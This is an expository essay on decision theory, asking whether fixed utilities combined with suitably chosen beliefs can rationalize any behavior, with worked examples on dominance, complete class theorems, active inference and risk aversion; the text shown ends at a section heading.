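# Whether any behavior can be rationalized by fixed values plus suitably chosen beliefs

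## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory explains a choice by how much the agent values each possible result and how likely the agent thinks each result is. It represents the values as a utility function and the beliefs as probabilities. Because a choice depends on both, very different combinations of values and beliefs can lead to the same choice. One can therefore hold the values fixed, vary the beliefs, and ask which behavior makes sense under at least one set of beliefs. Economists, decision theorists and researchers on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns which actions bring reward) have each worked on versions of this question. Their answers differ a great deal, mostly because they allow the beliefs to be about different things.

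In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives an example of how different beliefs and desires can produce the same behavior. Paul, a prehistoric hominid, sees a hungry tiger coming and runs. The obvious explanation is that he knows tigers are dangerous and wants to live, but Plantinga lists several others. Paul might like the idea of being eaten but doubt that this tiger will eat him, and so run off to find a better one. He might want to pet the tiger and believe that running away is how to do it. Perhaps he thinks the tiger is a recurring illusion and has resolved to sprint a mile whenever it appears, to keep his weight down. Or he might think he is in a 1600-meter race and the tiger is the starting signal. Plantinga uses the example to argue that if natural selection acts on behavior, useful behavior is poor evidence that a creature's beliefs are true.

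Plantinga changes the desires along with the beliefs, which makes the exercise easier. Suppose instead that Paul's only desire is to stay alive, and he walks straight up to the tiger. This seemingly mad act makes sense if he believes that tigers kill anyone who runs and ignore anyone who approaches.

Plantinga concedes that a single act is easy to explain, and that it is harder to see how most of a creature's beliefs could be false while its behavior stayed sensible. He replies that the errors could be systematic. *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (Plantinga 2000) describes a tribe whose members think everything around them is a witch or a demon, and who believe that this witch is good to eat and that demon is likely to eat them. Plantinga concludes that many systems of belief and desire would yield the whole course of a person's behavior. The witch case gives weaker support here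 than the race story, because the tribe is right about what is edible and what is dangerous, and its error about witches changes no decision. If Paul believed he was in a race, he would stop after 1600 meters whether or not the tiger had stopped. Stephen Law (2012) objects that the content of a belief plausibly has conceptual links to behavior, so one cannot pair the two at will. That objection concerns what it takes for a creature to have a given belief, whereas the mathematical question is only whether some probability distribution would make the behavior best.

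### Why a desire alone implies no action

Philosophers made the underlying point in the 1950s, in reply to analytical behaviorism, the view that having a belief or desire just is having a tendency to behave in certain ways. Gilbert Ryle, its best-known defender, had described a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps a coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Peter Geach replied in *Mental Acts* (1957) that this counts as rain-expecting behavior only if we assume the gardener wants the garden to do well. A disgruntled servant who wanted it ruined would expect the same rain but act differently. Geach's other example was Dr Johnson, who did penance in Uttoxeter market-place. Johnson may have begun by standing bareheaded until the threatened shower fell, and nobody could recognize that as expecting rain without knowing that he wished to do penance.

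Geach argued that beliefs lead to action only when combined with wants. Ullin Place, in *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999), notes that others added the converse, that wants also require beliefs about means and ends to lead to action. Ned Block gives an example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Someone who wants an ice cream cone will grasp one held out to him only if he knows what it is, and not if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease.

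Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), showed how hard it is to remove this dependence. He tried to define Jones's expectation of meeting his aunt at the railroad station using only bodily states that the meeting would satisfy and her absence would upset. The definition fails if Jones meets her but takes her for someone else. It also fails if Jones is at the railroad station but thinks it is the bus terminal, because her arrival may surprise him. Fixing each problem requires bringing in another belief or desire.

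Place did not think that this refuted Ryle, and compared the situation to Ohm's law. Voltage and resistance together determine the current in a wire, but neither alone is enough to predict it. The same comparison can illustrate the fixed-values question, with voltage as values, resistance as beliefs and current as behavior. With the voltage held constant, any positive current is possible given the right resistance. It is much less clear whether, with values held constant, any behavior is possible given the right beliefs.

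A change in beliefs and a change in values can produce the same behavior. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a forum post, describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both used to fund a malaria charity. Both thought that research on AI alignment had a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected value was therefore 100,000 lives, less than the charity could offer. Then both switch to alignment research. April now puts the chance of success at 10%, while Autumn still puts it at 0.001% but has come to value success at 100 trillion lives. The expected value is now 1 billion lives for both women, so they make the same donations, and nobody could tell from the donations which of them changed her mind about the facts. But if we already know that the donor values success at 10 billion lives, the switch shows that her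 probability has risen.

A commenter on the post adds that any policy is optimal under any beliefs if the rewards can be chosen freely. For example, if the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, the policy is optimal whatever the agent believes. The reverse problem, in which the values are fixed and the beliefs can be chosen freely, is harder.

### Utility, belief and expected utility

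A *state* is a full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about that bears on its payoffs. An *action* is something the agent can choose, and an *outcome* is what results from an action in a state. The *utility function* u gives each outcome a number that says how much the agent values it; where the action and the state together fix the outcome, u(a, s) is short for the utility of what action a brings about in state s. A *belief* is a probability distribution p over states, a *prior* before some piece of evidence comes in and a *posterior* after it. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utility over the states, weighted by the belief:

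EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dependence of action on both belief and desire with an umbrella, which also makes a convenient calculation. A desire to stay dry leads someone to carry one only if they think it might rain, and the thought of rain leads them to carry one only if they want to stay dry. Give this person four options and the following utilities:

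| Action | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a sound umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Wear a raincoat | 3 | 9 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Carry a broken umbrella | −1 | 8 |

If the person thinks the chance of rain is 30%, the sound umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and taking nothing has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. The raincoat has 7.2 and the broken umbrella 5.3, so the sound umbrella is best. If the person thinks the chance is 10%, taking nothing is best, with 9 against 7.8 for the sound umbrella. The utilities in the table are the same in both cases, so the change in belief alone changes the best choice. The switch comes at exactly 25%.

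Most agents act more than once and learn in between. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations, such as "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise take nothing". Its expected utility averages over what the agent might observe as well as over the states. A policy reveals more about the agent than a single act does, as an example from another comment on the same forum post shows. Someone who gives a startup a 10% chance of making $9 billion and someone who gives it a 90% chance of making $1 billion both expect $900 million. If both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the startup is going to succeed, Bayes' rule raises the 10% to about 18% and the 90% to about 95%. Their expected profits are now about $1.64 billion and $0.95 billion, so the first person would refuse an offer of $1.2 billion for the company and the second would accept it.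 For the second person to expect as much as the first, their probability of success would have to be 164%, which is impossible.

### Rationalizing an action, and the trouble with ties

To *rationalize* an action or policy, given a utility function u, is to find a belief under which it maximizes expected utility (EU). The *reachable set* contains every action or policy that some permitted belief rationalizes while u stays fixed. If P is the set of permitted beliefs, an action a is in the reachable set when there is a belief p in P under which EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every available action b. The set therefore depends on both P and u.

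In everyday life, we rationalize people's actions by attributing to them a belief and a desire that they probably have. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, we conclude that Jay has heard Sally will be at the party and will act on his desire to avoid her. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that such a rationalization is a causal explanation, meaning that the reason caused the action. In the technical sense, a belief can rationalize an action without causing it, even if the agent never held the belief and no sane person would.

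A rationalized action also doesn't have to turn out well. Chisholm gives an example against R. B. Braithwaite's definition of belief, on which acting on a true belief tends to get the agent what it wants. People who wished to survive have gone over Niagara Falls believing, correctly, that the water at the bottom is deep, and their action did not serve that wish. If they were also confident that deep water would save them, going over could still have maximized expected utility given their own beliefs and values.

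Because the definition uses ≥, an action that ties for best counts as rationalized, and some actions can be rationalized only by a tie. At a 25% chance of rain, the raincoat has an expected utility of 7.5, and so do the sound umbrella and taking nothing. Below 25% taking nothing beats the raincoat, and above 25% the umbrella does. So exactly one belief rationalizes the raincoat, and even that belief gives no reason to prefer it to the two alternatives. If either of its payoffs were slightly lower, no belief about the weather would rationalize it. The umbrella and taking nothing are each uniquely best under a whole range of beliefs. Paul's walk towards the tiger can be either tied or uniquely best, depending on what he believes. If he cares only about survival and thinks the tiger is a harmless pet, walking up and running away are equally good. If he thinks instead that tigers kill runners,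 walking up is uniquely best.

Allowing ties can make the question trivial. Suppose the utility function gives every outcome the same number c. Then every action has expected utility c under every belief, so all actions tie for best and the reachable set contains every behavior. If we instead require the action to be uniquely best, and there are at least two actions, the reachable set is empty. A claim that beliefs can rationalize any behavior therefore means little until we know that the agent prefers some outcomes to others and whether ties count.

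### What the beliefs can be about

In the umbrella table, the person knows the payoff of each action in each state and is unsure only whether it will rain, so their belief is a single number, the chance of rain. When only this number can vary, some behavior cannot be rationalized. Carrying the broken umbrella is worse than taking nothing whether or not it rains, so no belief can justify it. In general, the actions that no belief can justify are exactly the dominated ones.

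Now let the person also be unsure what the actions do. Someone might hold that there is a 50% chance of rain today, but that carrying the broken umbrella keeps the rain away. By that person's lights the broken umbrella is sure to bring a dry day with something useless to carry, which is worth 8, exactly as before. The sound umbrella has an expected utility of 7, the raincoat 6 and taking nothing 5. The superstition has made the hopeless action uniquely best without touching the value of any outcome. In the formula, the probability of an outcome now depends on the action:

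EU(a) = Σₒ p(o | a) · u(o)

where o runs over outcomes. One can restore the earlier form by building the superstition into the states, so that each state specifies what every action would lead to. The bookkeeping is then the same, but the space of permitted beliefs has become far larger. For agents that act over many steps, priors of this sort can enforce almost any policy.

Beliefs can also concern what information will arrive and how far to trust it. Suppose someone takes the sound umbrella when the forecast is dry and takes nothing when the forecast is rain. If this person knows that the forecast is right nine times out of ten, no prior about the weather rationalizes the policy. Taking nothing after a forecast of rain requires a posterior chance of rain of at most 25%, and taking the umbrella after a dry forecast requires at least 25%, but a forecast of rain cannot leave rain less likely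 than a dry forecast does. If the person instead thinks the forecast is wrong nine times out of ten and starts from even odds of rain, the posteriors are 10% after a forecast of rain and 90% after a dry one, and the policy is optimal. Expected information can also justify an action that has no other benefit, such as waiting by the radio for ten minutes before going out.

How much behavior fixed values can rationalize depends on which beliefs may vary: those about the state, the effects of actions, or future information. If payoffs are known and only beliefs about the state may vary, some actions cannot be rationalized. Allowing beliefs about the effects of actions to vary as well leaves very few such actions.

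## Which actions some belief can justify when the payoffs are known

When an agent has finitely many actions and states and knows the payoff of every action in every state, some belief justifies an action if and only if no mixture strictly dominates it. A *mixture* is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. It strictly dominates an action if its average payoff is higher than the action's payoff in every state.

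De Oliveira and Lamba (2025) call this the Wald-Pearce lemma in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*. Abraham Wald (1949) treated the problem very generally in *Statistical Decision Functions*, allowing infinitely many actions. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, David Pearce (1984) proved the finite version for players in a game, where the opponent's possible moves take the place of states.

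Take two states and three actions with these payoffs:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Let q be the agent's probability for state 1. The expected utilities are 3q for A, 3(1 − q) for B and 1 for C. A is worth at least 1.5 if q is at least 1/2, and B is worth at least 1.5 if q is at most 1/2. So no belief makes C the best choice. Neither A nor B dominates C by itself, because each pays 0 in one of the states. But an agent who tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B gets 1.5 on average in each state, so that mixture dominates C. So does any mixture that picks A with a probability strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

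This matters even if the agent can't randomize. The expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of its parts, so at least one part must be at least as good as the mixture. If the mixture beats C under some belief, then A or B also beats C under that belief. Which one does depends on the belief, and the mixture lets one argument cover all beliefs.

People seem to find it hard to spot when a mixture of actions dominates another action. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, reanalyzed data from online experiments in which people played games with random payoffs. Participants were about twice as likely to choose a dominated action when only a mixture dominated it as when a single action did.

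If C's payoffs rise to (2, 2), A beats C only if 3q > 2, and B beats C only if 3(1 − q) > 2, so C is best whenever q lies between 1/3 and 2/3. No mixture of A and B can dominate C any more, because the two payoffs of any such mixture add up to 3 and C's add up to 4. The threshold for C is (1.5, 1.5), where only q = 1/2 justifies it, and it then ties with A and B, like the raincoat at a 25% chance of rain.

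### Why the test works

No belief can justify an action if some mixture of actions has a higher payoff in every state. The mixture then also has a higher expected payoff under every belief, so for each belief, at least one action in the mixture does better than the original one.

The other direction is harder. Suppose that no belief justifies some action a. Then for every belief there is a better alternative, but it may be a different alternative each time, as with A and B above. We need a single mixture that is better in every state. De Oliveira and Lamba get from one to the other with an imaginary game against Nature. The agent picks a mixture α to replace a, Nature picks a belief q, and the agent's gain is

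G(α, q) = Σₛ q(s) · [u(α, s) − u(a, s)]

where u(α, s) is the mixture's average payoff in state s. Nature wants the gain to be small. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that it makes no difference who moves first:

min over q of max over α of G(α, q) = max over α of min over q of G(α, q)

Call this common value V. It can't be negative, because the agent is free to keep a and gain nothing.

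1. On the left, Nature moves first and the agent responds. V is zero exactly when Nature can find a belief under which nothing improves on a, which means that the belief justifies a. So V is positive exactly when no belief justifies a.
2. On the right, the agent commits to a mixture first. Nature's best reply is to be certain of the state in which the mixture does worst compared with a. So V is positive exactly when some mixture beats a in every state.
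3. Both sides are the same number, so no belief justifies a exactly when some mixture strictly dominates it.

With C at (1, 1), Nature's best belief is q = 1/2, which lets the agent gain 0.5 by switching to A or B. The agent's best mixture is a fair coin between A and B, which gains 0.5 in each state, so both calculations give V = 0.5. With C at (2, 2), Nature can choose any q between 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent cannot improve on C, so V = 0.

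*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) has a more geometric proof. Each action is a point, with its payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. Mixtures of A and B fill the line segment from (3, 0) to (0, 3). If C is at (1, 1), part of this segment lies above and to the right of C, where points are better in both states. If C is at (2, 2), no available point is better in both states, so we can draw a line through C with every available point on or below it. The slope of the line gives the belief. For example, the line x + y = 4 weights both states equally and corresponds to q = 1/2. The steepest line that works runs through C and A and corresponds to q = 2/3.

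A dominating mixture never needs more actions than there are states, a geometric result that Long (2024) proved in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory*. With ten actions and four states, if some mixture dominates an action, then a mixture of at most four actions does too. With two states, it is enough to check single actions and pairs. In Long's example, three actions pay (6, 0), (2, 5) and (3, 3) in the two states. Taking the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 pays about 3.33 in each state, so this mixture dominates the third action.

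### Adding states

The test depends on which states the agent considers possible. Put C back at (1, 1), where no belief justified it, and add a third state in which A and B pay 0 and C still pays 1. The coin toss between A and B now does worse than C in one state, so it no longer dominates. If the agent gives state 3 a probability of at least 1/3 and splits the rest evenly between the other two, C is best. (A stronger aversion to risk could rescue C as well, but that would change the utility function.)

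Adding a state doesn't always make C justifiable. If A and B both paid 2 in state 3, the coin toss would still dominate C. But as long as the old payoffs stay the same, adding a state never makes a justifiable action unjustifiable, because the agent can give the new state probability zero.

Alon and colleagues calculated how fast it grows when payoffs are random. They studied two-player games in which every ranking of a player's actions, for each move by the opponent, is equally likely. Treating the opponent's moves as states, their results give the expected number of actions that no other single action dominates. With two states and n actions the number is

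1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

If payoffs are random and independent across the two states, an action's chance of escaping dominance depends on its rank by payoff in state 1. The tenth-ranked action escapes only if it does better in state 2 than all nine actions above it, which has a 1/10 chance. Likewise, the action ranked k has a 1/k chance. For 1,000 actions, these chances add up to about 7.5, so on average more than 99% of the actions are dominated.

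The share of random actions that no other action dominates rises quickly as states are added. With three states, the formula from Alon and colleagues gives about 29 undominated actions out of 1,000. With 15 states, their lower bound gives at least 969. A given action dominates another in all m states with probability 1/2ᵐ, so few actions are dominated once 2ᵐ is much larger than the number of actions. Thirty states are enough to leave 99.9% of a million random actions undominated.

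These figures are upper limits on the number of actions that some belief can justify, because they ignore dominance by mixtures. In the first table, for example, A, B and C would all count as survivors. But mixtures seem to make little difference in large problems. Alon and colleagues simulated games in which both players had the same number of actions and payoffs were drawn from uniform or normal distributions. Allowing mixtures gave nearly the same number of survivors.

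Real payoffs are not random, and an action such as carrying a broken umbrella can be worse in every state for a systematic reason. Most real decisions have a great many states, and in those the test probably excludes mainly such actions.

### Rules that respond to evidence

Wald was mainly interested in statisticians, who see some data before they decide. They need a policy, which they call a *decision rule*. A rule is *Bayes-optimal* under a prior if no other rule has a higher expected utility under that prior. Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not Bayes-optimal under any prior, some Bayes-optimal rule does at least as well in every state. Results of this kind are called complete class theorems. *Complete Class*, a forum post by abramdemski (2018), proves a version for finitely many states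 and observations.

In the finite case, the result follows from the lemma if we treat each complete rule as a single action. A rule's payoff in a state is its average payoff over the observations the agent might make in that state. The prior can vary, but the probability of each observation in each state is fixed and known.

Suppose the agent must choose A or B after seeing a test that is right 80% of the time in both states. There are four possible rules:

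| Rule | State 1 | State 2 | Prior probability of state 1 that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 0 | 80% or more |
| Always B | 0 | 3 | 20% or less |
| Follow the test | 2.4 | 2.4 | 20% to 80% |
| Act against the test | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

Following the test means taking A when it indicates state 1 and B when it indicates state 2. Doing the opposite has a lower expected payoff in both states, so no prior justifies it.

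Each of the two choices in that rule makes sense by itself. Taking B after the test indicates state 1 is reasonable for someone who was already at least 80% sure of state 2, and taking A after the test indicates state 2 is reasonable for someone who was already at least 80% sure of state 1. An observer who saw only one of these choices could therefore find a belief to explain it, but no belief explains the whole rule, because nobody can start out at least 80% sure of both states.

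A test can also make it impossible to justify always choosing the cautious action. Without a test, many beliefs justified C, which has payoffs of (2, 2). Choosing C whatever the test shows still yields 2 in each state, but following the test yields 2.4, so no prior justifies always choosing C. Choosing C after the test indicates state 1 requires a prior of at most 1/3 for state 1, while choosing it after the opposite result requires a prior of at least 2/3 for state 1.

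When the reliability of observations is known, the share of rules that a prior can justify shrinks as the number of possible observations grows. Suppose there are ten possible observations that favor state 1 to different degrees, none of them conclusive. With two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. A prior can justify only the 11 rules that choose A whenever the evidence for state 1 is strong enough and B otherwise. Adding states, by contrast, makes more behavior justifiable.

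That restriction disappears if the agent can be wrong about the test, as with the umbrella carrier who thought the forecast was usually wrong.

*On Experiments* (2025) describes picking an admissible rule as equivalent to picking a prior, but an agent can follow a rule that fits a prior without having that prior. The user jessicata made this point in a comment on abramdemski's post, and abramdemski agreed. The comment compares this to Nash bargaining, a method for dividing gains between two parties. Its outcomes also maximize some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but the method doesn't work by choosing weights and maximizing the sum. A belief can still justify the same rules, but this is a reason not to infer the belief from the behavior.

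### Beliefs that rule out a state

So far we have allowed beliefs that give some states probability zero. Such a belief can justify an action that is never better than another and is worse in some states. Suppose action D pays 3 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, while A pays 3 and 0. An agent who is certain of state 1 expects 3 from both, so D ties for best and counts as justified. If the agent gives state 2 any positive probability, A is better.

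In *The comparative statics of dominance*, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2026) say that a mixture *strictly* dominates an action if it is better in every state, and *weakly* dominates it if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. A weakly dominates D but does not strictly dominate it.

*A Primer on Strategic Games* matches each kind of dominance to a kind of belief, and *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) adds a condition for an action to be uniquely best:

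| What the belief must do | What makes this impossible |
|---|---|
| Make the action at least tied for best | A mixture that is better in every state |
| Make it at least tied for best while giving every state positive probability | A mixture that is at least as good in every state and better in one |
| Make it the only best action | A mixture of the other actions that is at least as good in every state |

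C with payoffs (1.5, 1.5) shows why the last row needs its own condition. The coin toss between A and B has the same payoff as C in both states, so it doesn't even weakly dominate C. The belief q = 1/2 gives both states positive probability and justifies C, but no belief makes C the only best action.

These differences depend on exact coincidences in the payoffs. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* proves that for generic payoffs (all but a negligible set of payoff tables), any action weakly dominated by a mixture of the others is also strictly dominated by some mixture. For example, if D's payoff in state 1 were 2.99, A would have a higher payoff than D in both states. If it were 3.01, D would be the only best action for someone certain of state 1.

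The distinction affects how the complete class theorem should be worded. abramdemski's post and *On Experiments* both say that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal under some prior. The post defines admissible as not weakly dominated, which makes the claim wrong in one direction, since D is weakly dominated but Bayes-optimal for someone certain of state 1. For a finite problem, the theorem should require a prior that gives every state positive probability, which abramdemski calls a non-dogmatic prior.

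The post originally claimed something close to this, but jessicata objected with an example. An agent predicts the probability that a coin will land heads, and its loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Always predicting zero is admissible, because every other prediction does worse if the coin lands tails. But the agent's best prediction is whatever probability it gives heads, so it should predict zero only if it is certain of tails. abramdemski accepted the objection and edited the post, but suspected that the original claim might still hold for a finite set of actions.

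*A Primer on Strategic Games* proves that when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, any action not weakly dominated by another action or a mixture of actions is a best response to some belief that rules out no outcome. The coin example escapes this theorem because it allows infinitely many predictions. If the agent can predict only whole percentages, zero is the best prediction for any probability of heads h up to half a percent, so the agent no longer has to rule out heads. The basic lemma, that some belief justifies an action exactly when the action is not strictly dominated, also holds for some infinite sets. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends Pearce's result from finite sets of strategies to compact ones, such as all the predictions from 0 to 1. In the coin example, predicting zero is not strictly dominated, and certainty of tails justifies it.

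### The claim that some prior makes any behavior optimal

Active inference is a neuroscience theory, developed largely by Karl Friston, that organisms act to make their observations fit their model of the world. Papers on active inference often cite the complete class theorem for a much stronger claim than Wald proved. According to *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), for any behavior and any preferences "there are some priors that render the behaviour Bayes optimal". *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* likewise takes the theorem to suggest that every behavior, even pathological behavior, has such a prior.

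This claim is false if the payoffs are known and the prior is about the state. An agent with the payoffs in the first table who chooses C is a counterexample, and so is an agent who always acts against a test it knows to be 80% reliable. The theorem provides a prior only for undominated rules, a condition both papers omit.

Other papers word the claim more carefully. *What is value* says that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function. *Observing the Observer (I)* also refers to a pair, but does not require the rule to be admissible. If the cost function can vary, the claim is trivially true of any behavior, because all actions tie when every outcome has the same cost.

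The strong claim is easier to defend if prior beliefs can cover more than the state of the world. *What is value* replaces cost functions with prior beliefs about how hidden states change. These can include beliefs about what actions do, which can justify even carrying a broken umbrella.

In active inference, priors can also contain the agent's values. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), the loss is the negative logarithm of the evidence for the agent's model, so an outcome is worse the less probable the model makes it. As a simplified example, suppose the agent's model gives a payoff of 1 a probability of 80%, and payoffs of 3 and 0 a probability of 10% each. The loss is then about 0.22 for C and 2.30 for A or B, whatever the true state. C is now the best action, but only because the new prior has changed the agent's values so that it prefers a payoff of 1 to a payoff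 of 3.

This matters when these models are used in psychiatry. Parr, Rees and Friston (2018), in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, discuss "Bayes optimal pathology", in which a patient reasons correctly from a bad prior. The coherence therapy paper proposes asking what a patient would have to believe for the behavior to be optimal. If we hold the patient's values and the payoffs fixed, there may be no such belief. The behavior must then have another explanation, such as unusual values, a mistake about what the action does, or a failure to reason correctly.

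*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* treats the freedom to choose both priors and utilities as a problem for the field, because some behavior does come from faulty inference, probably including behavior seen in drug-induced psychosis and dementia. *Observing the Observer (I)* suggests fitting Bayesian and non-Bayesian models to the same behavior and comparing how well the data support each. This comparison can count against a Bayesian model only if the model restricts its priors and loss functions.

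## How attitude to risk changes what beliefs can justify

Two agents can rank every outcome in the same order and still differ in which actions beliefs can justify for them. This is because their utility functions can space the outcomes differently, and that spacing determines how willing each agent is to gamble.

Take actions A, B and C again, with C back at (1, 1), and suppose the payoffs are amounts of money in thousands of dollars. If the agent's utility is simply the amount, no belief justifies C. Now suppose that the agent's utility is the square root of the amount:

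| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.73 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.73 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

With probability q for state 1, the expected utilities are 1.73q for A, 1.73(1 − q) for B and 1 for C. C is at least as good as A if q is at most 1/1.73, or about 0.58, and at least as good as B if q is at least about 0.42. Any belief between 0.42 and 0.58 makes C best. The coin toss between A and B, which used to dominate C, now has an expected utility of only 0.87 in each state, below C's 1.

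This agent still prefers $3,000 to $1,000 and $1,000 to nothing. But the second and third thousand dollars together now add 0.73 to its utility, less than the 1 that the first thousand adds. Before, they added twice as much as the first.

### Risk aversion and concave functions

Menahem Yaari (1969) defined one agent as more risk-averse than another if the second accepts every gamble that the first would accept in place of a sure outcome. By John Pratt's theorem (1964), as Curello and colleagues state it, an agent with utility function v is more risk-averse than one with utility function u exactly when v = φ(u) for some strictly increasing, concave function φ.

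Because φ is increasing, both agents rank the outcomes in the same order. Concave means that φ of an average is at least as high as the average of φ:

φ(w·x + (1 − w)·y) ≥ w·φ(x) + (1 − w)·φ(y)

for any weight w between 0 and 1. The square root is concave. For example, the average of 0 and 3 is 1.5, whose root is 1.22, while the average of their roots is 0.87. The agent with square-root utility would give up a sure $1,000 for a chance of $3,000 only if the chance were at least 58%. The original agent would do so at 33%.

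The inequality reverses for a convex function, and a strictly increasing convex φ makes the agent less risk-averse. None of this requires the outcomes to be money.

### Why risk aversion adds actions and removes none

Greater risk aversion never removes an action from the set of actions that beliefs can justify, and it may add some. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) proved this for players in games, and *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) proved it for a single decision-maker. Both papers appeared in the same issue of *Econometrica*.

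The proof is short. Suppose some belief justifies action a under the original utility function. By the Wald-Pearce lemma, no mixture strictly dominates a. So for any mixture there is at least one state in which a's utility is at least as high as the mixture's average utility. In that state,

φ(utility of a) ≥ φ(average utility of the mixture) ≥ average of φ(utility) over the mixture

The first step holds because φ is increasing, and the second because φ is concave. So the mixture does not dominate a under the new utility function either. Since this is true of every mixture, by the lemma some belief justifies a for the more risk-averse agent.

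With a convex φ, every dominated action stays dominated, so the set of justifiable actions can shrink but not grow. If C pays (2, 2), beliefs between 1/3 and 2/3 justify it. Squaring all the payoffs makes C worth 4 in each state, but the coin toss between A and B is then worth 4.5, so no belief justifies C.

When attitude to risk changes, the belief that justifies an action may have to change too. In the umbrella example, the raincoat could only tie for best, at a 25% chance of rain. If each utility x in that table is replaced with √(x + 1), which is concave, the sound umbrella beats the raincoat at 25%, by 2.91 to 2.87. But at 17% the raincoat is the only best action, worth 2.96 against 2.94 for the sound umbrella and 2.92 for taking nothing.

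There is a formula for a belief that works. If p justifies action a under u, and φ has a slope φ′ that is positive and finite at each of a's utilities, then a belief proportional to

p(s) / φ′(u(a, s))

justifies a under φ(u). A concave curve lies on or below its tangents, so switching from a to another action b in state s gains at most φ′(u(a, s)) times the old gain. Dividing the probabilities by the slope cancels this factor, and the old gains average to zero or less under p. For the raincoat, the slope is 0.25 in rain and 0.158 otherwise, which turns the 25% into about 17%.

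In *Playing It Safe*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) call one action *safer* than another if the set of beliefs under which the agent prefers the first expands whenever risk aversion rises. With two states, and neither action better in both, an action is safer exactly when both of its payoffs lie within the range of the other's. The sound umbrella's utilities, 6 and 8, lie between the raincoat's 3 and 9, which lie between the 0 and 10 of taking nothing. So as risk aversion rises, the raincoat replaces taking nothing as the best choice under some beliefs, and the umbrella replaces the raincoat under others.

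So far we have let the agent hold any belief about the state. Suppose instead we know that the agent's probability for state 1 is between 45% and 55%. With the original utilities, those beliefs can justify A and B but not C, while with the square roots they can justify only C. Greater risk aversion has therefore removed A and B. A, for example, now needs a probability of at least 58%, which is outside that range.

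### How far this can go

No amount of risk aversion can justify carrying the broken umbrella, because taking nothing is better in both kinds of weather and stays better under any increasing φ. Risk aversion can make an unjustifiable action justifiable only when a mixture dominates it but no single action does, as with C and the coin toss.

With enough risk aversion, suitable beliefs can justify every action that no other single action weakly dominates. Call such an action a. Any action with different payoffs does worse than a in some state. We can make φ so concave that, in each state, falling even slightly short of a's payoff lowers φ far more than any improvement on that payoff could raise it. We then choose probabilities that make the shortfalls in different states comparably serious. Every alternative now loses more where it falls short than it gains elsewhere, so a is best. With 1,000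 random actions and three states, this would cover the roughly 29 actions found in the earlier calculation, which ignored mixtures.

Weinstein found limits of this kind for games, where players also reason about what the others will do. The set of strategies that survive such reasoning is largest when players are extremely risk-averse and smallest when they are extremely risk-loving.

### Not knowing the probabilities

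Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Battigalli and colleagues use the model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005). In it, the agent considers several probability distributions over the states and has a belief about which one is right. The agent works out an action's expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and then averages them, weighted by that belief. The more concave φ is, the more the agent dislikes actions whose expected utility depends on which distribution is right.

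Suppose one forecaster gives state 1 a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, and the agent trusts them equally. With the original payoffs, A has an expected utility of 2.7 if the first forecaster is right and 0.3 if the second is. The average is 1.5, which is more than C's 1. If φ is the natural logarithm, the average of φ across the two forecasts is −0.11 for A and B and zero for C, so C is best. If φ is the square root, the average is 1.10 for A and B and only 1 for C, so φ is not concave enough to make C best.

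Battigalli and colleagues proved that greater ambiguity aversion, like greater risk aversion, never makes a justifiable action unjustifiable. The agent can still justify the action by holding a different belief, for instance one that puts nearly all its weight on a distribution under which the action does well. The researchers acknowledge that the result might seem counterintuitive, because an ambiguity-averse agent finds actions with uncertain prospects less attractive for a given belief.

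The result fails for the *maxmin* rule, which is the limit of this model as ambiguity aversion grows without bound. A maxmin agent judges each action by its lowest expected utility under any distribution the agent has not ruled out. In an example from the same paper, with payoffs scaled up to whole numbers, four actions pay (21, 0), (0, 21), (7, 7) and (6, 18) in states 1 and 2. The agent considers only two distributions, certainty of state 1 and certainty of state 2. At even odds, an ambiguity-neutral agent prefers the fourth action, so it remains justifiable at every finite degree of ambiguity aversion. A maxmin agent never chooses it, because the first action is best if only state 1 is possible, the second is best if only state 2 is possible, and the third is best if both are possible, since its worst payoff is 7 and the fourth's is 6. These three cases cover every belief, because the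 maxmin rule ignores how likely each distribution is.

### Which changes in payoffs always enlarge the set

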